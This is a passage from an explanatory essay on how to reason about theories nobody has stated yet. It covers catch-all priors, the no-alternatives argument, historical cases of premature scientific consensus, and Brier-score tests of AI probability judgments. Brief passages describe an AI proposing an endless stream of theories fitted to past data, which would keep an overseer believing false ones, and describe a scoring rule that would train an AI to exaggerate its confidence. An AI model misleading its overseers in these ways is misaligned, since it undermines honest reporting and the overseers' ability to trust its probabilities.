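An AI that had reported 94% would now have to lower that to 78% or less, although nobody has observed anything new. An overseer who had kept the reserve and guessed that x was 0.9 would move from 68% to 67%.

Earman himself was not satisfied with this method, because it gives later theories smaller and smaller priors. If each new theory takes half of what is left of a 20% reserve, the tenth gets about 0.02%. A theory's prior then depends on how late somebody thought of it, which has nothing to do with whether it is true. An AI could use up nearly the whole reserve on its first few dozen ideas. Earman also doubted that the method could describe scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes how people judge the old ones.

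### Going back over the old evidence

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a method they call open-minded Bayesianism, in which scientists reserve probability for unstated theories but never give it a number, so it can't run out. Until somebody states a new theory, scientists assign probabilities assuming that one of the stated theories is true. When a new theory is stated, scientists return to their original priors, give the new theory a prior, shrink the others in proportion and update all the theories on the old evidence.

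In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless kitchen and one in ten billion for a careful one. If she started with even odds, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

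Then she realizes that her test strips might be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Even with a prior of only 1%, this explanation has a posterior of about 98%. Her earlier calculation was correct for the explanations she had listed, but she had left this one out.

Her warning was that the result was very surprising even under the better of her two theories, since a careless kitchen would produce at most one positive in five about three times out of four. A result is a warning only if it is improbable compared with the other results that the theory allows. A low likelihood alone is not enough, since a fair coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. An AI can check for this automatically, and should report when the result is improbable in this sense under every theory on its list.

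An ordinary Bayesian's predictions eventually approach the correct ones if the true hypothesis has a positive prior from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee. An endless stream of false theories, each made to fit the data so far, could keep its predictions from approaching the correct ones. This flaw matters for systems that produce theories quickly.

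Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 20 times, and an AI proposes that something fixed the exact sequence in advance and that the next toss will be heads. This theory gives the 20 tosses a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives them about one in a million. An overseer who gave the theory a prior of 1% would now favour it by more than 10,000 to 1. The next toss has a 50% chance of refuting it, but the AI can then propose another theory that fits all 21 tosses, so the overseer could go on believing false theories forever.

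The paper's solution gives a new theory no advantage from old data. It assigns the theory the same likelihood on past observations as the learner's own predictions had at the time, so only later observations can raise the theory's probability. This stops the stream of theories made to fit past data. It would also give general relativity no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers already had the measurements. That seems too harsh for a theory that nobody adjusted to fit the orbit, but it is a sensible default for an AI's theories when nobody can reconstruct how the AI searched for them.

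### Ranges, and where the limits come from

An AI could use many numbers for the reserve instead of choosing one. In *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg describes applying Bayes' rule to each member of a set of probability assignments and keeping all the answers. Kyburg notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher would have objected, because he thought Bayes' theorem applied only when people had an exact prior.

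Suppose the reserve in the first example could be anything from 10% to 50%, H₁ and H₂ split the rest in the ratio 5 to 3, and x could be anything from 0 to 1. The posterior for H₁ then lies between 35% and 94%. This range reflects the uncertainty more honestly than the single figure of 94%, but it is harder to use. If the reserve could be anything up to 100%, the range would extend down to zero, and further data would hardly ever raise its lower end. So someone has to justify an upper limit on the reserve.

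The best basis for deciding how much probability to reserve is a track record. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that a theory's prior should be the success rate of similar theories. Salmon found Reichenbach's case for this unconvincing, but he agreed that priors should draw on scientific experience. The same idea works for theories nobody has stated. Suppose the theory that eventually won was missing from the AI's first list in 12 of 40 earlier disputes in some field. A reserve of about 30% would then be a reasonable start.

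The 40 disputes have to include those in which the list of stated theories was complete, or the sample will have the same bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's sample. In quantum gravity, no dispute has ended yet, so there is no record on which to base a reserve, and any figure, whether 5% or 95%, would be an opinion.

### When a search finds no rivals

Scientists often justify keeping little probability for unstated theories by saying that they looked hard for alternatives and found none. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when this is a good reason. They ask whether a theory H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They use this standard instead of truth because anyone can invent endless rivals to H that differ only in ways nobody could observe.

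Their model has four variables:

- T is the statement that H is empirically adequate.
- F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative to H and have not found one.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist. An alternative has to meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. A version of H with a different value for some parameter does not count.
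- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which also depends on the scientists' ability and their computing power.

They make five assumptions. First, once the number of alternatives is known, F does not change the probability of T. Second, the difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives. Third, more alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, more alternatives never make H more likely to be adequate. Fifth, there are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller number makes H more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, also makes a failed search more likely.

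From these assumptions they prove that F raises the probability of T. If yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability that H is adequate in that case, and fᵢ the probability that the search fails (averaged over levels of difficulty), then

$$P(T\text{ and }F)-P(T)\,P(F)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_i-f_k)$$

When i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and when i is larger, neither can be positive. So no term in the sum is negative, and the last assumption makes at least one positive. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain that there are.

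The theorem does not say how large the increase is. Suppose there are either no rivals or ten, with equal probability. H is adequate with a probability of 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are ten, so its probability starts at 0.50. If searchers would miss all ten rivals half the time, finding none raises it to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5\times0.1}{0.5+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.475}{0.75}\approx0.63$$

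If they would miss all ten 95% of the time, it rises only to 0.51. An AI's failed search is therefore weak evidence that no rival exists, unless the AI usually finds rivals when they do exist, and the tests described above suggest that many models search narrowly. Overseers can estimate the miss rate by giving the AI problems for which they already know every answer, though real theories may be harder to find.

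Using more searchers helps if they fail independently. If twenty independent searchers each miss all the rivals 95% of the time, all twenty would fail only about 36% of the time, and that failure would raise the probability of H to 0.69. If the twenty were copies of one model with the same blind spot, their failure would leave it at 0.51.

A failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard, as Dawid and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that searchers would miss the rivals 50% of the time or 95% of the time. Finding no rivals raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.56, and raises the probability that the miss rate is 95% by about the same amount. The failure supports H less as the overseer becomes more confident that the search was hard.

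Dawid and colleagues also show that the expected number of rivals can be misleading. Someone could be 99% sure that there are at most ten rivals, yet the expected number would be infinite if the remaining 1% were spread over larger numbers k in proportion to 1/k². An overseer should ask an AI for the probability that there are no serious rivals, or only a few, rather than for the expected number.

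### The dispute over string theory

Richard Dawid had already used this kind of reasoning to defend string theory in papers from 2006 and 2009, where he called it the argument of no choice. Physicists who trust string theory can't yet appeal to experiments, but many of them believe that no other theory meets all the requirements.

The argument has worked before. From the 1980s on, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could explain their data on how particles get their mass, and in 2012 experimenters found a Higgs particle. Dawid and colleagues point out that the physicists were confident in the general mechanism, not in any particular version of it. Dawid and colleagues also suggest that a record of such successes in a research programme is a reason to expect few alternatives to its next theory.

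The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk rejected this kind of defence in *Nature* in 2014. They argued that a theory must be testable by observations that could count against it, and that mathematical results need not apply to the real world. Experiments have refuted attractive theories before, including the simplest grand unified theory, which implied that protons decay faster than the measured limits allow. That theory came from the same tradition as the Higgs mechanism, so a fair account of the tradition's track record has to include it.

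Philippe van Basshuysen argues in an "empiricist note" that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of what it describes. An empiricist could certainly reject the probabilities that the proof requires. Nobody has observed how many theories of quantum gravity are possible, so it is hard to say what would justify a 50% probability that there are no rivals.

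The effect depends heavily on the initial probability that H has no rivals. If that probability is 5% instead of 50%, and searchers miss all ten rivals half the time, the failed search raises the probability of H only from 0.14 to 0.18. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument makes a significant difference only with artificially chosen priors. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. This may be right for particle physics in the 1980s, when experiments had repeatedly confirmed the field's theories. It is less convincing for quantum gravity, where no theory has passed a test that its rivals would fail.

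The assumption that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of rival theories may also be wrong, since a complicated problem may allow more solutions. Frederik Herzberg's *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without this assumption. But an overseer still has no estimate of how often physicists miss rival theories of quantum gravity.

The theorem is correct, but "confirms" here means only "raises the probability", so even a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as confirmation. Ellis and Silk are therefore right to reject the argument as a substitute for experiments, even though a failed search for alternatives can provide some evidence for a theory.

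The premise that there are no alternatives may also soon prove false. If Chandrasekaran's theory is sound, it is an alternative to string theory as a theory of gravity, though not as a theory of all the forces. In the example with ten rivals or none, finding one would show that there are ten and lower the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.10. AI systems that propose theories quickly will test every no-alternatives argument by proposing rivals.

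### What an AI should report

An AI that gives a probability for a theory should list the theories it compared, with the prior and likelihood of each, and say whether the probability assumes that one of them is true. If the probability does not assume this, the AI should give the prior for the catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true, the reason for that prior, and the range of likelihoods it allowed for the catch-all. It should also describe how it searched for rival theories and how often the same method misses rivals on problems with known answers.

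For the example with H₁ and H₂, the AI could write: "The data make H₁ 15 times as probable as H₂. If one of the two is true, the probability of H₁ is 94%. I started with a 20% chance that both are false, because the right theory was missing from my first list in about a fifth of earlier cases. The probability of H₁ is between 66% and 94%, depending on how well an unstated theory would predict these data."

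## When have scientists agreed too soon?

An AI can use past disputes to decide how much probability to reserve for unstated theories only if somebody has studied how those disputes went. Historians have written a lot about premature consensus, which is agreement among scientists that is firmer than the evidence of the time supported. Nobody had thought of the right theory in the heredity cases, but in the four cases below somebody had suggested the right answer, or an important part of it, while most scientists were still confident of the wrong one.

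### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from its heat. He assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball, that its surface has been cold ever since, and that heat escapes from the inside only by conduction through solid rock. The cold outer layer then thickens with time, so the older the Earth is, the more slowly the temperature rises with depth. The age is

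$$t=\frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

where T is how much hotter than the surface the Earth was at the start, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth today, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used 3,900°C for T and 0.036°C per metre for G. With κ at about 37 square metres a year, the formula gives 100 million years. His measurements were rough, so he allowed anything from 24 million to 400 million.

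Other calculations seemed to agree. The only plausible source of the Sun's energy known at the time was the gravitational energy released when it formed, and Kelvin worked out that this could keep it shining for 100 million years at most. In 1899 John Joly, an Irish geologist, divided the salt in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year and got about 90 million. Kelvin later lowered his own figure to about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

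Kelvin's mistake was to assume that heat moves only by conduction. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, writing in *American Scientist* (2007), show that better numbers would not have fixed his estimate, because his method still gives between 24 million and 96 million years with the best modern values. John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, saw the mistake in 1894. He failed to persuade Kelvin privately and published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. If the deep interior flows, it carries heat upwards and keeps the rock near the surface warm for much longer. Perry calculated that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a flowing interior would fit the same measurements at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

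In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that experiments gave no reason to think hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. This answered Perry's suggestion about conduction but not his suggestion about flow. Kelvin knew from the tides that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth's interior are as rigid as steel, but Perry pointed out that rock could be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years. Few people who cared about the Earth's age could follow the argument, and Perry, who revered Kelvin, did not press it.

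Many people believe that Kelvin went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. But in 100 million years, conduction brings heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, which contain about 5% of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Adding radioactive heat to his calculation therefore hardly changes the answer. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also names the neglect of everything except conduction as the main error. (For the Sun, a missing heat source really was the problem. It runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had conceived of.)

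Radioactivity also gave geologists a way to date rocks. By 1907, measurements of the lead in uranium minerals had shown that some rocks were more than a billion years old. This new evidence changed people's minds about 45 years after Kelvin's estimate. Perry's correct criticism had by then been in print for 12 years, with little effect.

### Continental drift

Perry's flowing interior would have helped Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles turn up on both sides of the Atlantic, and so do matching rock formations. Ancient glaciers left marks in India and other places that are now hot.

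Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. This conflicted with good evidence that continents are made of lighter rock and float on the denser rock below, so a land bridge could not simply sink. But Wegener's theory had faults too. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also claimed that Greenland was moving west by more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times too fast.

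Wegener's opponents were more confident than these objections justified. One American geologist said in the 1920s that accepting Wegener's theory would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again. By about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the mantle carry the continents along, which is close to the modern view, so the lack of a mechanism can't fully explain the opposition. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists objected largely to Wegener's way of working. They thought a scientist should collect facts and weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to be arguing for one. Geologists in South Africa and parts of Europe took drift more seriously.

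Geologists changed their minds about continental drift in the 1960s, when ships measured the magnetism of the ocean floor. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records the field's direction as it cools. Surveys found matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on either side of the undersea ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms at the ridge and spreads both ways. This pattern is hard to explain if the sea floor is fixed. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move, about half a century after Wegener proposed it.

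### Stomach ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine) by reducing stomach acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that most of their ulcer patients carried a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the main cause of ulcers.

Scientists had seen bacteria in ulcerated stomachs as early as 1875. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes why few of them followed this up. An influential researcher, Edward Rosenow, blamed bacteria that spread from the teeth and tonsils, but others could not repeat his experiments. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that very high acidity could cause ulcers on its own. His operation, which cut the nerve that controls acid production, remained the most reliable treatment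 until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, and some looked for an "ulcer type" of personality.

The success of acid-reducing treatment was weaker evidence than it seemed that acid alone caused ulcers. The treatment would also relieve an ulcer if bacteria damaged the lining and acid then attacked it. The two theories differ on what happens when treatment stops, because any remaining bacteria should bring the ulcer back.

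In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. He had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, even though a paper he cited had warned about it. Palmer seems to have confirmed what nearly everyone in the field already thought, though his study is usually said to have made scientists abandon the bacterial hypothesis. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study appeared. Only 4 mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built from it.

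A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him. By 1978 specialists were openly discussing the return of ulcers after acid treatment ended. Warren saw the bacteria the next year. Marshall later drank a culture of them and became ill. In 1994, forty years after Palmer's study, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

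### BICEP2 and the dust

The fourth error lasted less than a year. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second. The expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe. The number r is the strength of these waves relative to the density variations that later became galaxies.

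On 17 March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found the pattern. In Stanford's announcement, *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation*, Carey (2014) wrote that the data made dust in our own galaxy a "highly unlikely" explanation. Andrei Linde, one of the inventors of inflation theory, called the results "a smoking gun". Six weeks later CERN Courier's *BICEP2 finds evidence of cosmic inflation* (2014) still presented the results as the first direct evidence for the theory.

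In *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) found that r, a measure of the strength of primordial gravitational waves, was about 0.20. The evidence looked overwhelming, because the data were about 34 billion times as probable with waves of that strength as with none. But this figure compared a sky with gravitational waves to a sky with neither waves nor dust, and dust also produces B-mode polarization.

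The case against dust was much weaker. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, so it could not use colour to separate dust from ancient light. Comparison with an older telescope's data at another frequency favoured ancient light by a factor of only about 3. The team also used models of the dust, which predicted a signal 5 to 10 times too weak. These models assumed that about 5% of the dust's light is polarized, but nobody had published a map of polarized dust for that part of the sky. In one model, the value of r left over after subtracting the dust was roughly

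$$r\approx0.20-13p^2$$

where p is the polarized fraction. If p is 5%, r is still 0.17. If p is a little over 12%, nothing is left. The version of the paper published in June acknowledged that public data could not rule out enough dust to explain the whole signal.

By then Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, had fitted both explanations to the data and measured the misfit with χ², for which lower is better. On the most relevant part of the data, waves alone scored 1.1 and dust and other foreground sources alone scored 1.7. On all of the data at BICEP2's frequency, waves scored 8.5 and the foregrounds 7.2. These scores mean that the first set of data is about 1.3 times as likely under waves as under the foregrounds, and the second is about 2 times as likely under the foregrounds as under waves. So data from the telescope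 that had disfavoured an empty sky by a factor of 34 billion barely distinguished between the two serious explanations.

Flauger and colleagues also found a probable source of the 5%, which agreed with a map that the Planck satellite team had shown at a conference in 2013 and had not meant for calculations. The map probably included unpolarized light from distant galaxies, which would make the dust look less polarized than it is. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) objected that neither side should rely on digitized slides for such an important matter.

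The region had little dust, and the BICEP2 team had expected it to have little polarized dust as well. *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* (2017) explains that the first does not guarantee the second. The BICEP2/Keck and Planck teams then pooled their data, and *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for gravitational waves. Dust was not the only reason the result changed. *Reanalysis of the BICEP2, Keck and Planck Data* (2017) points out that new data from the Keck Array, BICEP2's successor, also suggested a much lower r than BICEP2 had.

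Inflation may still be right if the gravitational waves it produced were weaker. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) finds that r is below 0.033, about a sixth of the value announced in 2014. There was also less consensus about the 2014 result than in the other three cases, because critics publicly raised the problem of dust within two months.

### When early confidence was right

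Scientists have also correctly believed in things before anyone detected them. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was right about Neptune, but he later made the same kind of argument for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

In 1846 Le Verrier used the motion of Uranus to calculate Neptune's position. Some astronomers had wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed so far from the Sun. Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune the first night he looked, within one degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier was partly lucky. His calculation put the planet much too far from the Sun, but its direction in the sky came out nearly right for that year.

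In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the closest point of Mercury's orbit was moving round the Sun faster than Newton's law of gravity predicted, by 38 seconds of arc per century (about a hundredth of a degree). He suggested that one or more small bodies closer to the Sun were the cause. A country doctor wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and announced the planet Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades. A few thought they had seen it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sighting. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. His change looked ad hoc and was also wrong, but he was right to suspect the law of gravity. Einstein explained the motion with general relativity in 1915.

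After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers could reasonably expect that another unseen body was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier's mistake was to keep believing in this supposed planet, Vulcan, until he died in 1877, even though repeated searches had failed to find it.

The neutrino took longer to find than Neptune. In one kind of radioactive decay, a nucleus gives up a fixed amount of energy, but the electron that comes out carries a different share of it each time. In 1930 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an invisible particle, the neutrino, takes the rest. Niels Bohr preferred to think that energy is conserved only on average. If so, an electron might sometimes come out with more than the fixed amount, but experiments showed a sharp upper limit. In 1934 Enrico Fermi built Pauli's particle into a theory that predicted how often electrons of each energy should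 appear, and its predictions were good enough that most physicists came to accept the particle. That year Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls concluded that there was no practical way of ever detecting it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, using a nuclear reactor as the source.

Physicists had similar grounds for believing in the Higgs boson, which they proposed in 1964 and found in 2012. The theory containing it had correctly predicted the masses of two other particles, the W and the Z, which experimenters discovered in 1983. Precise measurements in the following decades also narrowed down how heavy the Higgs boson could be if it existed. Some rival theories left it out, and Stephen Hawking bet $100 that nobody would find it.

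### Could anyone have told the difference at the time?

To judge whether scientists have agreed too soon, it is more promising to ask which assumption would reverse their conclusion if it were false, and whether anyone has tested it, than to rely on their confidence or on agreement between methods. Le Verrier was as sure of Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, as he had been of Neptune. Kelvin had different methods that agreed on the age of the Earth, but his estimate was far too low.

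| Belief | Assumption it depended on | Evidence for the assumption at the time | Belief correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is at most 400 million years old | Heat escapes only by conduction | The Earth is rigid over hours | No |
| Continents stay in place | Solid rock cannot flow | Floating continents suggested that it can | No |
| Bacteria do not cause ulcers | Bacteria cannot live in the stomach | A large study with an unsuitable stain | No |
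| BICEP2 saw gravitational waves | Dust is only about 5% polarized | No published map of that region | Unsupported |
| Neptune exists | Newton's law holds far from the Sun | It worked for the nearer planets | Yes |
| Vulcan exists | Newton's law holds close to the Sun | It worked for the more distant planets | No |
| The neutrino exists | Energy is conserved in every decay | A sharp upper limit on electron energies | Yes |
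| The Higgs boson exists | The theory behind it is right | Correct masses for the W and the Z | Yes |

The neutrino and the Higgs boson had the strongest support, because in both cases the theory had passed tests of a kind that the main alternative might well have failed. In the first four cases, the evidence for the crucial assumption was missing, indirect or poor. But Neptune and Vulcan had almost the same support, and only looking for the planets could show which one existed. The table also benefits from hindsight. Conduction is easy to pick out now as Kelvin's crucial assumption, but in 1862 he could have listed several others that turned out not to matter.

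Famous errors are not a random sample either. Suppose scientists reach 1,000 confident agreements, of which 50 are wrong. Historians write about 40 of the 50, because they make good stories, and about only 20 of the 950 that were right. Two thirds of the agreements a reader hears about will be mistakes, although only 5% of all the agreements were wrong.

Warning signs have the same problem. Suppose that in all 50 errors a respected critic had raised an objection that nobody answered, as Perry did, and that the same thing happened in 190 of the 950 correct cases. An agreement with an unanswered critic would then be wrong in only 50 of 240 cases, or about 21% of the time. To learn how well a sign predicts error, someone has to count how often it also appears when scientists were right, and historians rarely do.

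Radomski and colleagues think that premature rejections of a good theory are "quite rare", and name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers as the most prominent cases. They argue that some scientists usually keep defending the theory, which leads to controversy instead of consensus. But their list can include only errors that somebody has since discovered, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

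### When is agreement evidence?

Several writers have proposed tests for whether outsiders should trust a consensus. The philosopher Boaz Miller asks what best explains the agreement. Scientists might agree because they know something, or because they share a bias, want the same grants or all happened to be misled. In a 2013 paper, he argued that knowledge is the likely explanation when the scientists share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and those who agree come from varied social backgrounds.

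Oreskes adds, in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), that critics must have had a real chance to be heard and that the community should be open to new information. She stresses diversity because people with similar backgrounds may not notice an assumption they share. The American rejection of continental drift does badly on this test, since geologists elsewhere often disagreed. Kelvin's case is harder to judge, because Perry published his criticism in one of the world's leading journals but hardly anyone weighed it.

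Peter Vickers sets the strictest test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He holds that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, in a community that is large, international and diverse. He argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. This is hard to check for the nineteenth century, when nobody polled scientists, and anyone defending the rule can say after an error that the community was too small or too uniform. But the standard excludes the four errors above fairly easily. Geologists in different countries disagreed about continental drift, ulcer specialists never settled on one cause, and the BICEP2 announcement had critics almost at once.

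The test is less useful for rejecting claims, because the neutrino would have failed it in 1934. No theory of quantum gravity comes close to 95%. An overseer can use the test to identify claims that are safe to rely on, but most new claims from an AI will fail it whether or not they are true.

Bayes' rule shows why diversity matters so much. Suppose that experts always accept a true claim, and that each has a 50% chance of accepting a false one. If 20 experts judge independently and all accept the claim, the Bayes factor in its favour is 2²⁰, or about a million. Now add a 5% chance that, if the claim is false, some shared mistake leads all of them to accept it anyway. The probability of unanimous agreement on a false claim is then about 0.05, so the factor drops to about 20. With a thousand experts it would still be 20. Only a smaller chance of a shared mistake can raise it, and that requires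 experts who use different methods and assumptions. (The same goes for agreement among AI systems.)

### Can scientists share too much?

Scientists can also come to share a mistake by reading one another's results. Zollman (2007) studied this with a computer model of a scientific community. Each scientist chooses between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows how often the old method works, but the new one could be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists use whichever method they think is better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

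Anyone who gives up on the new method stops producing evidence about it. If everyone gives up, nobody can discover the mistake, because more trials of the old method produce no evidence about the new one.

An example that is not Zollman's shows how communication can make this worse. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The true rate is 50.1%, so the new method is better. Five scientists each start with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the new method, and each runs 1,000 trials per round. By chance, about 46% of these experiments will have fewer than 500 successes and so count against the better method.

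If the five share all their results, they always hold the same belief, and there is about a 42% chance that a run of bad luck eventually makes them all give up together. If they never communicate, each has about a 46% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five do is only 0.46⁵, or about 2%. But in isolation, nearly half of them, on average, will be stuck with the worse method and never hear of the others' success. With a few links between them, the scientists who persist can persuade the rest to return to the better method.

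In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer links between scientists were more likely to reach the right answer in some settings, but they took longer. He later used ulcers as an example, writing that Palmer's study was "too influential" and that the bacterial theory might have won sooner if fewer people had read or believed the study. The paper search by Radomski and colleagues undermines this, since researchers had largely dropped the theory before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues also argue that a widely read mistake has more readers who might catch it, which Zollman's model leaves out, and they can't find another historical case that fits.

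Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the effect appears only in a narrow range of the model's settings, where the community is small, each experiment yields little data and the two methods are almost equally good. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) calls problems in this range "hard". If the new method in the example could work either 55% or 45% of the time, and the true rate is 55%, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would have under 500 successes. A typical experiment would favour the true rate over the false one by a factor of about 500 million, so sharing results would be very unlikely to do harm.

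Scientists seldom know in advance whether their problem is hard in this sense, so the model is a poor reason to keep results secret. A more robust finding is that communities do better if some members keep working on the less popular option for a while. A funding agency can support this work by reserving some money for minority theories, without hiding anyone's data. It also has to know when to end that funding. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists divided can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Once Warren and Marshall's results had held up, every year of disagreement left patients on treatments that did not cure them.

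## How well do AI systems judge scientific claims that can be checked?

Researchers can test an AI on thousands of claims they already know to be true or false. They hide the answers, ask the AI for the probability that each claim is true, and score its responses. This can reveal mistakes much faster than waiting for new evidence. Geologists waited about 45 years for the evidence that overturned Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Several teams ran such tests on AI systems in 2026.

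### How to score a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability p and the outcome θ, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average squared difference over all N claims:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose that half of the claims in a test are true. An AI that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 without reading any of them, so a score above 0.25 on this test is worse than the AI would get by expressing complete uncertainty. For example, an AI that gives every claim a probability of 0.3 scores 0.7² = 0.49 on the true claims and 0.3² = 0.09 on the false ones, or 0.29 on average.

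The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating their real probability. Someone who believes a claim with probability q and says p expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, someone who believed a claim at 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so training an AI on that rule would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

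A bad Brier score can come from poor calibration or poor discrimination. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the claims by the probability the AI gave them, and then

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of the group that is true. Despite the name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole test, so higher means better discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the test, and is 0.25 when half the claims are true. The AI that always gives a probability of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.2² = 0.04 and a resolution of 0, so its score is again 0.04 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.29.

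Another measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If half the claims were true, an AI that gave 0.2 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one would have an AUROC of 1 but a poor Brier score of 0.325. An overseer who learned that 0.2 meant true and 0.1 meant false could still use its answers very effectively. An overseer could not do this with the AI that always gives 0.5, because its numbers contain no information about which claims are true.

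### Biological evidence, one result at a time

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how well models weigh real laboratory results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for the main test, from three fields:

- **Drug effects.** A drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
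- **Gene dependency.** A line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow.
- **Genetic association.** A DNA variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

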